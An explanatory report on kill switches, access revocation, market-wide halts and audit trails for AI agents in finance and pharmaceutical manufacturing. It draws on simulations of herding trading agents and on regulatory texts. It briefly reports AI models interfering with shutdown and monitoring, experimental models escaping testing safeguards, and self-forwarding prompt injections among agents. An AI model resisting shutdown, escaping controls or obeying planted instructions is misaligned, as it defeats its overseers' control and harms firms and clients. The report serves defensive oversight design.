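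AI models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down or monitor them, so a firm shouldn't treat an instruction to stop as its kill switch. The kill switch and the monitoring software should run under logins the agent can't use, on systems it can't change. Staff should confirm that the agent has stopped by checking the trading venue's list of open orders or the mail server's log, rather than relying on the agent's own message.

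Another way to stop an agent is to shut down its host program. The model then can't act through that program, whatever text it produces. But this doesn't recall actions that have already reached another system, and it may miss sub-agents on other machines. Many servers automatically restart a program that closes unexpectedly, so staff have to turn that feature off or the agent may be running again within seconds.

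Revoking access makes the broker's order system, the mail server or the database reject the agent's requests. It is the best protection against parts of the agent that nobody knew were running, if they use the revoked credentials. Robinhood's customers do something like this when they disconnect an outside agent from their accounts. Revoking access works best when each agent has its own login. If the letter agent shares a login with the client service team, revoking that login also locks out the people who would have to take over.

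A firm should be able to use all three. Closing the gate and revoking access are the most important, because they don't depend on the model's cooperation or on finding every process.

### When a supplier hosts the agent

Who can trigger each kind of stop depends on how much of the agent the supplier runs. A firm that rents only the model still runs the host program and can use all three methods itself. If the supplier runs the whole agent, the firm may control only the agent's access to the firm's systems.

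| Way of stopping | Firm runs the agent and rents the model | Supplier runs the whole agent | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Firm | Firm or supplier | Everything, until the model complies |
| Ending the process | Firm | Supplier, or the firm if the supplier provides a control | Actions already sent; sub-agents elsewhere; scheduled jobs |
| Revoking access | Firm, for its own systems | Firm, for its own systems; supplier, for systems that it owns | The agent's work in other systems; orders already at a venue |

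ESMA requires firms to be able to suspend or terminate outsourced algorithms without the provider's consent or intervention, which is a useful test of arrangements for stopping an agent. A firm that has to phone the provider's support desk would fail. A stop button on the provider's website is doubtful, since it works only while the provider's systems do. Revoking the agent's access to the firm's own order system passes, because the provider has no part in it.

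An agent that writes letters and is hosted by a supplier is harder to stop if it sends them from the supplier's mail system. The broker can cut off the agent's access to client files, but letters already drafted may still go out. The broker could avoid this by requiring all letters to pass through its own mail server.

In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (2026), Duffus and May warn that a bank employee assigned to stop a system has no real authority to do so unless the supplier's contract grants it, which older software contracts typically don't. They also recommend that contracts require prompt notice of incidents and model changes. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, but a bank can easily check their warning by reading its own contracts.

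The supplier can also stop the model when the firm wants it to keep running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill from July 2026, could make this more common. It would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). A shutdown would also halt every customer's agents in the middle of their work. RTS 6 already requires trading firms to plan for the loss of an external supplier.

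The same planning makes a firm more willing to use its kill switch. Duffus and May argue that if managers won't turn off a failing system because essential work would stop, the kill switch "exists only on paper". A broker could keep enough trained staff to answer the most urgent letters by hand and send the other clients a standard notice of delay. It should try this for a day, since staff who haven't written a complaint reply in a year may be slower than planned.

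### How much an agent does before it stops

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute. When something goes wrong, the monitoring system sends an alert within the five seconds that RTS 6 allows. A person takes three minutes to review the alert and decide to stop the agent, and the stop takes another minute to reach every system.

| Stage | Time | Actions by one agent | Actions by ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
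| Alert | 5 seconds | 1.7 | 17 |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 60 | 600 |
| Taking effect | 1 minute | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 4 minutes 5 seconds | About 82 | About 820 |

Most of the actions happen while the person is deciding. A faster alert would hardly change the total, but an automatic pause would remove the three-minute decision from the delay and leave about 22 actions for one agent. If the gate pauses the agent by blocking every action, the pause takes effect almost at once and only about two actions get through. The person can then take three minutes or longer to decide whether to restart the agent or stop it completely.

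Automatic pauses will sometimes be false alarms. For the letter agent, sending a letter ten minutes late is rarely a problem. For a trading agent, a pause that only blocks new orders can do harm, because existing orders stay in the market at prices that may be out of date. The pause should cancel those orders too.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a kill switch triggered by the model's internal confidence signals, which they prefer to the confidence stated in its output. A firm that rents its model may not have access to these signals. The trigger would also miss errors the model makes confidently, so a firm would still need triggers based on the agent's actions, such as a burst of orders or a run of refusals at the gate.

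If a person has to decide, the firm can shorten the delay by setting the conditions for stopping the agent in advance. Duffus and May recommend giving one named person the authority to stop each high-risk system, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters. That person will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so it would be sensible to let anyone on monitoring duty pause the agent, but only the named person or a deputy restart it. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test periodically whether the right staff can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

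Limits on totals restrict the damage an agent can do during the delay. Eighty-two orders of $5,000 could add up to $410,000, but the trading agent's ten-minute limit would cap the total at $15,000.

The calculation also assumes that the monitoring system identifies the problem. Knight's software sent its first warning email about an hour and a half before trading began, but nobody treated it as a warning. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute completes 900 actions in 45 minutes.

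With slower agents, nearly all the harm happens before anyone notices the mistake. The letter agent sends 200 letters in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, so a four-minute delay in stopping it lets out fewer than two more. But if its mistake is a misleading sentence that no gate can detect, the broker may learn of it only when a client complains three days later, after 600 letters. The broker would reduce the harm much more by reading a sample of letters every morning than by making its kill switch faster.

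### Actions that nobody can cancel

An unexecuted trading order is unusually easy to undo because it waits at a venue under an identifier, and the venue will delete it on request. Few of an agent's other actions have a similar waiting stage in which they can be cancelled.

Even in trading, the kill switch can't undo an order that has already executed. If the trading agent wrongly sells 60 shares at $41 and the price rises to $43, buying them back costs $120 more than the sale brought in, before any fees. The EU rule for venues requires them to be able to revoke completed trades when their own systems malfunction, but it doesn't list a member's faulty agent as a reason for revoking a trade.

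A firm can't recall a sent letter. It can send a correction, but the client may already have acted on the original, and if the letter disclosed someone else's account details, the harm is done as soon as the client reads it. The firm may be able to restore deleted data from a backup, but if the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deletes a database at 4 pm, the firm still loses 16 hours of work. The deviation agent is safer in this respect if it works only in a system with a proper audit trail, because the plant can then recover anything the agent changes.

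The best remedy is to make more actions wait before they take effect. The broker could hold each letter for 30 minutes before sending it. At 25 letters an hour, about 12 would still be unsent when the agent was stopped, and staff could cancel them as a trading firm cancels orders. Software can delay deletion too, by hiding a file at first and erasing it 30 days later under a login that the agent doesn't have.

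A waiting stage helps only if someone finds the fault before the wait ends. A 30-minute hold is useful against a sudden burst of letters but not against a misleading sentence that takes three days to discover. Holds are also unsuitable for actions that lose their value quickly, including most trades. If an action is both urgent and irreversible, a firm has to rely on limits and prior approval, or keep the agent from taking it.

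### What banks have in place

Nobody has published a reliable count of the banks that can stop their AI systems. The figure in circulation comes from *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), but the survey behind it didn't ask whether banks had a kill switch.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. Respondents chose which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks. In a press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", but they had said only that their institution was least prepared in that area.

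The 34% reflects how prepared banks were to stop AI relative to the other three areas, so it could include a bank with a tested kill switch and exclude one with no kill switch whose reporting was even worse. The survey also counted people, so several could have worked for the same bank, and the question covered AI in general, with no separate figure for agents. Even if the 230 had been a random sample, the 34% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The survey suggests that many bankers see stopping AI as a weak point, but it can't show how many banks are unable to do it.

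A larger poll had more useful questions but wasn't limited to banks. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals worldwide. Its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. According to ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes. An agent taking 20 actions a minute would take 1,200 in that time. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Some of those who didn't know how quickly they could halt a system may have colleagues who do, though that would help only partly in an emergency.

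A regular test is more informative than a survey answer. The firm can start an agent in a test environment, let it create a sub-agent and a scheduled job, and then ask someone on duty, without warning, to stop it. Staff then time the stop and count the actions carried out after the order to stop. They should keep the test running past the job's scheduled time, since they may not be able to tell until then whether the stop missed it.

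In late 2026, US banks began to restrict agents more tightly, starting with outside agents that customers had connected to their accounts. Mills (2026) reported on this in *Scoop* in October. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, writes that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had either restricted these agents or blocked them completely. The banks had difficulty telling whether a customer had authorised an agent's actions. This also makes it difficult to stop agents selectively, because a bank that can't distinguish an agent from its customer may have to lock out both.

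Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened controls on their AI agents after experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The banks are separating agents from critical systems, restricting the agents' credentials and improving their own ability to detect and stop harmful activity. One source said they are also limiting how long agents can work and making backup plans in case they have to shut one down. The article relies on unnamed sources and doesn't give the number of banks making each change.

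A limit on working time is a simple automatic stop that works even if nobody notices a problem. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute and has to stop after ten minutes can take only 200 actions, as long as the host program doesn't immediately start another run.

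## Stopping many agents at once

A firm's kill switch stops only that firm's agents. This may not be enough when agents at many firms run on the same model and read the same news, because they can make the same decision within minutes. Suppose 200 customers at each of ten brokers use an agent like the example trading agent, and a false report of a cut profit forecast reaches all 2,000 agents. Each agent sells 60 shares at $41, an ordinary order worth $2,460 that passes every pre-trade control. Together they sell 120,000 shares worth about $4.9 million, which could sharply lower the price of a thinly traded stock. Each broker sees only 12,000 of those shares and has little reason to stop agents that are following their instructions.

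The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has the same concern. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee found that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each system worked as intended.

### How similar trading agents are

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents. All 15 read past prices, 14 read news, and 12 used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Wang and Saxena cite research on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

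Similar agents don't always make a market less stable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports experiments in which language models used less varied strategies than people but based their trades more on what an asset was worth, and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do. Similar agents are most dangerous when something misleads them all at once, such as a false headline.

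### The US exchange pause

US exchanges can already stop everyone from trading a stock, whichever firm caused the problem, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. Wang and Saxena describe the version for large stocks, in which the price can't move more than 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

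Suppose a stock has traded at $100 for some time, so the lower limit is $95. If a flood of orders pushes the price to $95 within seconds and keeps it there, the pause begins 15 seconds later. But if the price falls steadily by $2 a minute for four minutes, the average falls too, and the limit falls with it. When the price reaches $92, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the stock has lost 8% without reaching the limit.

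LLM agents can cause this slower kind of fall because they take so long to decide. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the academic designs, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

### Controls missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena rated the 15 designs with a checklist called FARSIGHT, which covers how agents cope with market shocks and attacks. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. None described both recording a news item's source and confirming the item with another source before trading on it.

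Seven of the designs have published code, but none of that code enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an order to sell once losses reach a set level) outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a figure the model writes in its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent that monitors risk, but the published code contains neither.

These are research prototypes, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. A US broker that connected one to the market would have to add pre-trade controls under the Market Access Rule. A paper may also leave out a control that the working system has. So the audit is better evidence of what developers will find missing when they copy these designs than of which controls brokers currently use.

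### Simulating a false headline

To find out what harm could result from the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. In every description, the model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

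The models also acted on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold after reading a version of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false 2013 tweet reporting an attack on the White House and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, but in 96% when the researchers replaced the name with "the President". Gemini had apparently recognised the old hoax from its training data, which would not help against a new one.

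The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Ordinary investors bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Up to 800 agents held 300 shares each and decided every four minutes, at staggered times, with the same probabilities as the model they represented. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, with three kinds of shock:

- A false headline, which lowered the price by only 0.1% when there were no agents.
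- A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes by an outside trader, which lowered it by 2.6%.
- An outside crash, in which a trader sold 220,000 shares over five minutes and lowered the price by 9.2%.

With 400 agents, the false headline made the price fall by about 9.6% on average, whichever model the agents represented. Much of this fall is due to the speed of the sales. In the simulation, ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. An outside trader who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price has to fall about $2.50 to attract enough buyers. If nearly all of the 400 agents sell 300 shares each within four minutes, they sell about 470 a second, and the price has to fall nearly $6. The simulated market also becomes thinner as prices become more volatile, which deepens the fall.

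An attacker could profit from this without breaking into any agent, by selling borrowed shares, posting the headline and buying the shares back after the agents sell.

The table shows the mean deepest fall with 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek did.

| Control | False headline | Outside sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
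| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic halt outside the model | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation of news by another source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the five-minute average fell along with the price. It started about twice per run in the outside crash, but the agents still made the crash worse.

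The automatic halt worked against all three shocks. It freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three standard deviations within a minute, which in this market is less than 0.3%. The exchange pause allows a fall of 5%, so part of the difference between the two is that the halt is more sensitive. An exchange would have trouble using such a tight limit because its pause also stops the ordinary investors who would buy the stock and bring the price back up.

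The halt was sensitive enough to trigger even in hours without a shock, when it stopped the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents would be idle for about 24 minutes of each quiet hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the loss limit, this looser halt still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

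Each firm can run such a halt itself, since the trigger is a public price. If every firm did so, their agents would all stop at about the same time without a central switch. But the halt gives a firm little protection if other firms don't install it. If half of 400 agents had no halt, those 200 would probably be enough to cause a crash. In the simulation, 200 DeepSeek agents without controls pushed the price down by at least 5% in 92% of runs with the false headline.

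### Halting an agent or selling its position

The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, but the agent keeps its shares. Many investors instead use a stop-loss, which sells the shares at that point. Wang and Saxena also tested stop-losses, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

A stop-loss makes sense for one small investor, whose sale hardly affects the price. If hundreds of agents have similar stop-losses, the first sales lower the price enough to trigger more stop-losses, and those sales lower it further. The automatic halt did not prevent this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. In the outside crash, the price fell by more than half in all 150 runs that had both stop-losses and the automatic halt.

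A halt could leave customers holding a falling stock when bad news is true, so the researchers simulated a case in which the company's value did fall by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the automatic halt and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

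This result depends on ordinary investors who know what the stock is worth and always buy when it is cheap. In a real crash, buyers may be unsure and stay away for hours. The simulated agents also owned their shares outright, so they could lose no more than they had invested. A halt is riskier for an agent caught halfway through a hedged trade. In an example from Wang and Saxena, a two-part trade in options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) can lose at most $400 per contract, but up to $9,900 if the protective part is missing. A halt should therefore still let a person close the agent's positions.

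### How much depends on shared timing

The simulation's most important assumption is that all the agents share the same four-minute decision cycle. Their decisions are staggered, but every agent reacts within four minutes of the headline. Real agents use different software and run on different schedules. When each simulated agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash of at least 5% in 13% of runs, down from 100% with the shared cycle. But 600 agents caused one in 97% of runs. Varied timing therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but doesn't remove the danger.

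Splitting up the sales had a similar effect. When each agent sold its shares in four orders instead of one, 200 agents no longer caused crashes, but 400 still did in every run. Giving the agents five different investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, also prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the size of the market. The simulated stock is thinly traded, since selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is only about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But each simulated agent held $30,000 of the same stock. If each sold only $2,460, like the example trading agent, it would take about 18,000 agents to sell the same total.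 That many customers are unlikely to have given their agents the same thinly traded stock, though this is more plausible for a popular stock.

The results for the false headline are more reliable than those for the outside sale and crash. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold on the headline, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual answers. The researchers also had Luna make each agent's decisions live instead of using the earlier probabilities, and the market crashed about as often. The agents' reactions to falling prices varied much more and were based on only nine answers for each situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the outside sale into a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the sample.

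Luna's response to the Pentagon hoax suggests that a more sceptical model would sell less often on false news. A faster model wouldn't necessarily be safer. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the outside crash to 35.9% because they sold sooner as prices fell. The automatic halt and loss limit together reduced the fall to 9.2% again.

### The Bank of England's proposals

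In 2026, Bank of England officials began to discuss controls that would act on the whole market. The Bank told a parliamentary committee in April that it was testing whether AI agents might herd, or all trade the same way, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June it joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a project to study language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market (BIS's *Project Logos*, 2026).

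Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made the best-known proposal on 30 June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said research could explore whether markets need a kill switch or similar safeguard, able to "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI causes a crash. She also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. Seers (2026) reported that the market-wide switch was under consideration, but Breeden gave no design, trigger or timetable for it. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

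By November the Financial Policy Committee wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, but it thought firms still made only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. Business Quarter reports that in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of full respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents might collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

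The Bank of England and the FCA convene an AI advisory group whose members have raised several objections to kill switches. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that using a switch to shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. Members also thought agents might act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some doubted that AI posed a new risk compared with ordinary trading algorithms, but others replied that its unpredictability and scale made it different.

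The objection about payments is strongest against a switch that turns off a whole model or system. It applies much less to a halt on agents' orders in one stock, such as the halt Wang and Saxena simulated. Speed is a problem for any switch a person has to operate, since the simulated crashes were over within minutes, so a central switch would have to work automatically, with a trigger officials chose in advance.

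A central switch has other problems. An exchange can't stop only the agents unless brokers mark which orders come from them, and brokers may not know when a customer has connected an agent to an ordinary account. Stopping all agents would also remove those that were buying. The simulation had plenty of ordinary investors to replace them, but if agents became the main market makers, halting them could make a fall worse. Attackers could also trigger the switch with false news.

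Regulators would do better to start by requiring each broker to run an automatic, price-triggered halt outside the model. This would avoid the need for a single switch and cover firms that don't install a halt voluntarily. Regulators would still need to set different triggers for thinly and heavily traded stocks, and to exempt orders that reduce risk.

### Agents outside markets

An exchange can pause trading because every order in a stock passes through a trading venue, and a falling price shows that something is wrong. Letter agents and deviation agents have no common venue or price. Suppose 40 brokers use letter agents built on the same model, and an update makes 1% of the letters misstate a fee. If each broker sends 200 letters a day, 80 letters a day would be wrong, but only two from each broker. Each broker might treat the few complaints it receives as isolated mistakes.

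Members of the advisory group recognised this problem at their June meeting. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), errors that spread slowly may become apparent only when someone compares several firms. Members suggested standard reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's failures. They also thought agents that influence many consumers at once might need kill switches.

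The model's supplier is the most obvious substitute for an exchange, because it handles every request to the model it hosts and can withdraw a faulty version. Withdrawing it would also stop agents that work properly, though, and the supplier doesn't see the clients' complaints and can't easily tell which of its customers' letters are wrong. It also has no control over copies of an open-weight model that firms run themselves.

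Companies that run shared channels can do more in some industries. Payment networks already check transactions for fraud and against limits, whether a person or an agent started them. A messaging platform could similarly limit how many agents receive one message, which would help against prompt injections that tell each agent to pass them on. Wang and Saxena estimate the spread by multiplying the number of agents that read each message by the chance that a reader obeys and forwards it. If that chance is 10.7%, the lowest rate they cite for attacks on leading models, ten readers per message produce an average of 1.07 new infections, so the message can keep spreading. With five readers, the average is about 0.54 and the message will die out. The true rate may be lower, since the 10.7% includes models that follow the planted instruction without forwarding the message.

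Letters and deviation reports mostly stay between a firm and its clients or inspectors, so they don't pass through a shared channel where they could be stopped. Regulators can more easily notice a common fault because they can compare reports from many firms, but they take days or weeks to act. It would probably be most practical for firms to report faults promptly to both the regulator and the supplier. The supplier could then warn everyone who uses the same version of the model, and each firm would stop its own agents. This would be far too slow for trading, but it could prevent thousands of wrong letters if the brokers would otherwise take weeks to notice the pattern.

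## Recording what an agent did

A firm can find the cause of an agent's mistake, or warn others about it, only if it has a record of what the agent did. Drug makers have the most detailed rules on such records. These rules work well for showing what an agent changed but help much less in showing why.

### What Part 11 requires of an audit trail

Part 11's main requirement is section 11.10(e), which eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* reproduces from the federal regulations. Its phrases have these practical meanings:

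- "Secure": the people whose work the audit trail covers can't alter it. An agent shouldn't be able to either.
- "Computer-generated" and "time-stamped": software writes each entry automatically and adds the date and time, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory.
- "Independently record": the entry comes from something other than the operator who made the change. A model that writes a log of its own work doesn't meet this requirement.
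- "Operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records": reading a record isn't on the list, so an audit trail can comply without showing what an agent read before it made a change.
- Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information": the old value has to remain visible.

The firm must also keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it covers, and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

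The audit-trail clause in 21 CFR Part 11, §11.10(e), doesn't mention the operator's identity or the reason for a change. According to Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, many quality and IT teams assume they meet the clause if they log who changed what and when, and inspectors who look further soon find gaps.

Since 2003, the FDA's policy has been not to enforce the audit-trail clause directly. It adopted the policy while reconsidering Part 11, which it expected to amend, but the clause was still there in June 2026. Under the policy, the FDA still enforces any predicate rule that requires a firm to document dates, times or the order of events, or to keep earlier entries readable. It also still enforces other parts of section 11.10, such as limits on who can use a system and checks that a user has the authority to alter a record.

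The FDA advises firms to decide whether they need an audit trail by assessing the risk to product quality, safety and the integrity of the record. It says audit trails can be particularly appropriate when users create, modify or delete regulated records in normal operation. Almost all of the deviation agent's work is of this kind, so a plant would struggle to justify running it without an audit trail.

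### Annex 11 and its draft revision

In the current Annex 11, the European Commission also leaves room for judgement by asking plants to consider, based on risk, an audit trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. Each change or deletion needs a documented reason, which Part 11 does not require. Plants must review their audit trails regularly. For records that support the release of a batch, they should be able to print a copy that shows whether any data has changed since the original entry. *Events in an Audit Trail and Determination of GMP-Relevant Data* notes that the revision would extend audit trails to the creation of data.

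The draft revision, which European inspectors wrote with PIC/S, would make audit trails a general requirement for systems in which users can create, change or delete data. Each entry would have to show who made the change and in what role, the old and new values, and the date, time and, where relevant, time zone. The system would have to record each event when it happened, not at the end of the process, and prompt the user for a reason. No user could edit the audit trail. Someone who didn't do the work would review the trail, normally before the batch is released.

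Read literally, the draft's logging rule doesn't cover an agent's edits. It requires systems to log "all manual user interactions" and defines a user as an individual at the company, so an agent isn't a user and its edits aren't manual. A plant shouldn't rely on this reading. The draft's glossary defines an audit trail as a record from which someone can reconstruct how an electronic record was created, changed or deleted, and this definition doesn't mention manual work. PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, the companion draft on documentation, also makes the firm accountable for the integrity of records it produces with AI.

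The final text may close the gap. GMP Publishing's *EMA* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for both documents.

### Order records

In securities trading, SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a US broker's order ticket to show the terms of the order, any change or cancellation, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the execution price. The ticket must also identify the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered the order, or note that the customer entered it electronically. EU trading firms must record each client order and each decision to deal, and their reports to regulators must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. These firms must also synchronise their clocks, typically to within a millisecond for algorithmic trading, so that investigators can put events at different firms in order.

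Trading rules are better suited to decisions made by software, since the EU reports have a field for the algorithm. They are weaker on recording the reasons for a decision. A plant in Europe has to document why someone changed a temperature, but a broker doesn't have to record on the order ticket why anyone wanted to sell. Neither the trading rules nor the plant rules require the firm to record what the agent had read.

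### A worked entry

Suppose a refrigerated product must stay between 2 and 8 °C. An alarm goes off at 02:10, and the deviation agent later drafts a report that gives the temperature at the time as 8.4 °C. That afternoon the agent changes the figure to 4.8 °C, so the report now describes a product that never left its permitted range. If the plant supplies both Europe and the US, its audit trail should contain something like this:

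| Field | Entry | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Record and action | Deviation report 1182, "temperature at alarm", modified | Part 11 |
| Old value | 8.4 °C | Part 11 |
| New value | 4.8 °C | Draft Annex 11 |
| Date and time | 14 October 2026, 14:32:07, UTC+2 | Part 11; draft Annex 11 for the time zone |
| User and role | deviation-agent-02, drafting | Annex 11; draft Annex 11 for the role |
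| Reason | "Corrected to match operator's note" | Annex 11 |

The entry answers the question of what changed, but it also makes the change look harmless. People often swap two digits when they type, and the reason sounds sensible. To find out whether the change was right, an investigator would also need these details:

| Detail | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A quality associate typed "check the report against the operator's note and fix any mismatch" at 14:29 |
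| Documents read | The operator's note, version 1, which gives 4.8 °C; the agent did not open the equipment log |
| Model and settings | The dated model version, its randomness setting, and version 14 of the firm's standing instructions |
| Tool call | A request to set "temperature at alarm" in report 1182 to 4.8 |
| Gate decision | Allowed, because 4.8 appears in the equipment log for this batch |
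| Approval | A named reviewer approved the report at 14:51 on a screen that showed only the final text |

The equipment log shows 8.4 °C at 02:10 and 4.8 °C an hour later. The operator had written down the later reading, and the agent relied on that note. The gate checked that the figure was somewhere in the log but not that it was the reading for 02:10, and the reviewer couldn't see that anything had changed. The plant could now fix all three problems by telling the agent to treat the equipment log as the authority on temperatures, making the gate compare times as well as values, and showing the reviewer each change. With only the audit trail, the plant would probably have blamed a typing error.

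It isn't settled whether the plant must keep the details in the second table. Under the FDA's narrow reading, a record that no predicate rule requires is outside Part 11 even if the firm keeps it electronically. The draft Chapter 4 goes further and would require firms to treat all data on which they base quality decisions as raw data, and to keep processed data traceable enough for someone to reconstruct every processing step. A deviation report is processed data in this sense. The operator's note and the agent's tool calls are among the steps that produced it, so a European plant should expect to keep them.

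### Applying ALCOA+

ALCOA+ is the usual standard for judging whether a record is trustworthy. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* lists its nine attributes, all of which can apply to the temperature change:

- An attributable record identifies its source. Pharmastate Academy's *DATA INTEGRITY* allows this to be "a person or a computer system", so an entry under the agent's own login can qualify. An entry under a login that the agent shares with six employees can't.
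- A legible record is one that people can read and follow. A trace may be 80 pages of structured text in which the temperature change takes up one line, so the plant needs software that displays the steps in order.
- A contemporaneous record dates from the time of the event. If the host program writes the whole log when a run ends, a crash halfway through can erase the evidence of everything the agent had already done.
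- An original record is the first capture of the information, or a verified copy of it.
- An accurate record matches what happened. The audit-trail entry is accurate, because the agent did change 8.4 to 4.8. The report is not.
- A complete record leaves nothing out. It includes the calls that the gate refused and the drafts that the agent abandoned, since a refused attempt to change the temperature would interest an investigator as much as a successful one.
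- A consistent record has its events in the right order. If the gate's clock is 40 seconds ahead of the database's, the log will show the change before the permission for it.
- An enduring record survives for as long as the firm needs it. A trace that exists only on the model supplier's servers may disappear under the supplier's own deletion schedule.
- An available record is one that people can find and use. The draft Annex 11 rules out flat, locked files, because reviewers must be able to search and sort the data. A folder of PDFs would fail.

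According to Pharma IT, the draft Chapter 4 adds a tenth attribute, "traceable", and the longer list is called ALCOA++. The draft Annex 11 still uses nine.

Searching records matters more for agents than for most software, because some faults are visible only when many records are viewed together. The packaging site's mistaken ratings, described in Pharmaceutical Online, are an example.

### Which record is the original

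In the example, the equipment log is the original record of the temperature, since the sensor captured the reading first. The operator's note is an original record of what the operator wrote. The agent drafted the deviation report from other records, so it is a derived record.

The original record of the agent's actions is the trace that the host program, the gate and the database captured as each step happened. It should include the exact text sent to the model on each call. During a long run, host programs often replace earlier parts of this text with a summary to fit the model's input limit. If the program saves only the shortened version, the firm loses the original. The plant can save each version of a document once and refer to it in each step, instead of storing the same equipment log 30 times.

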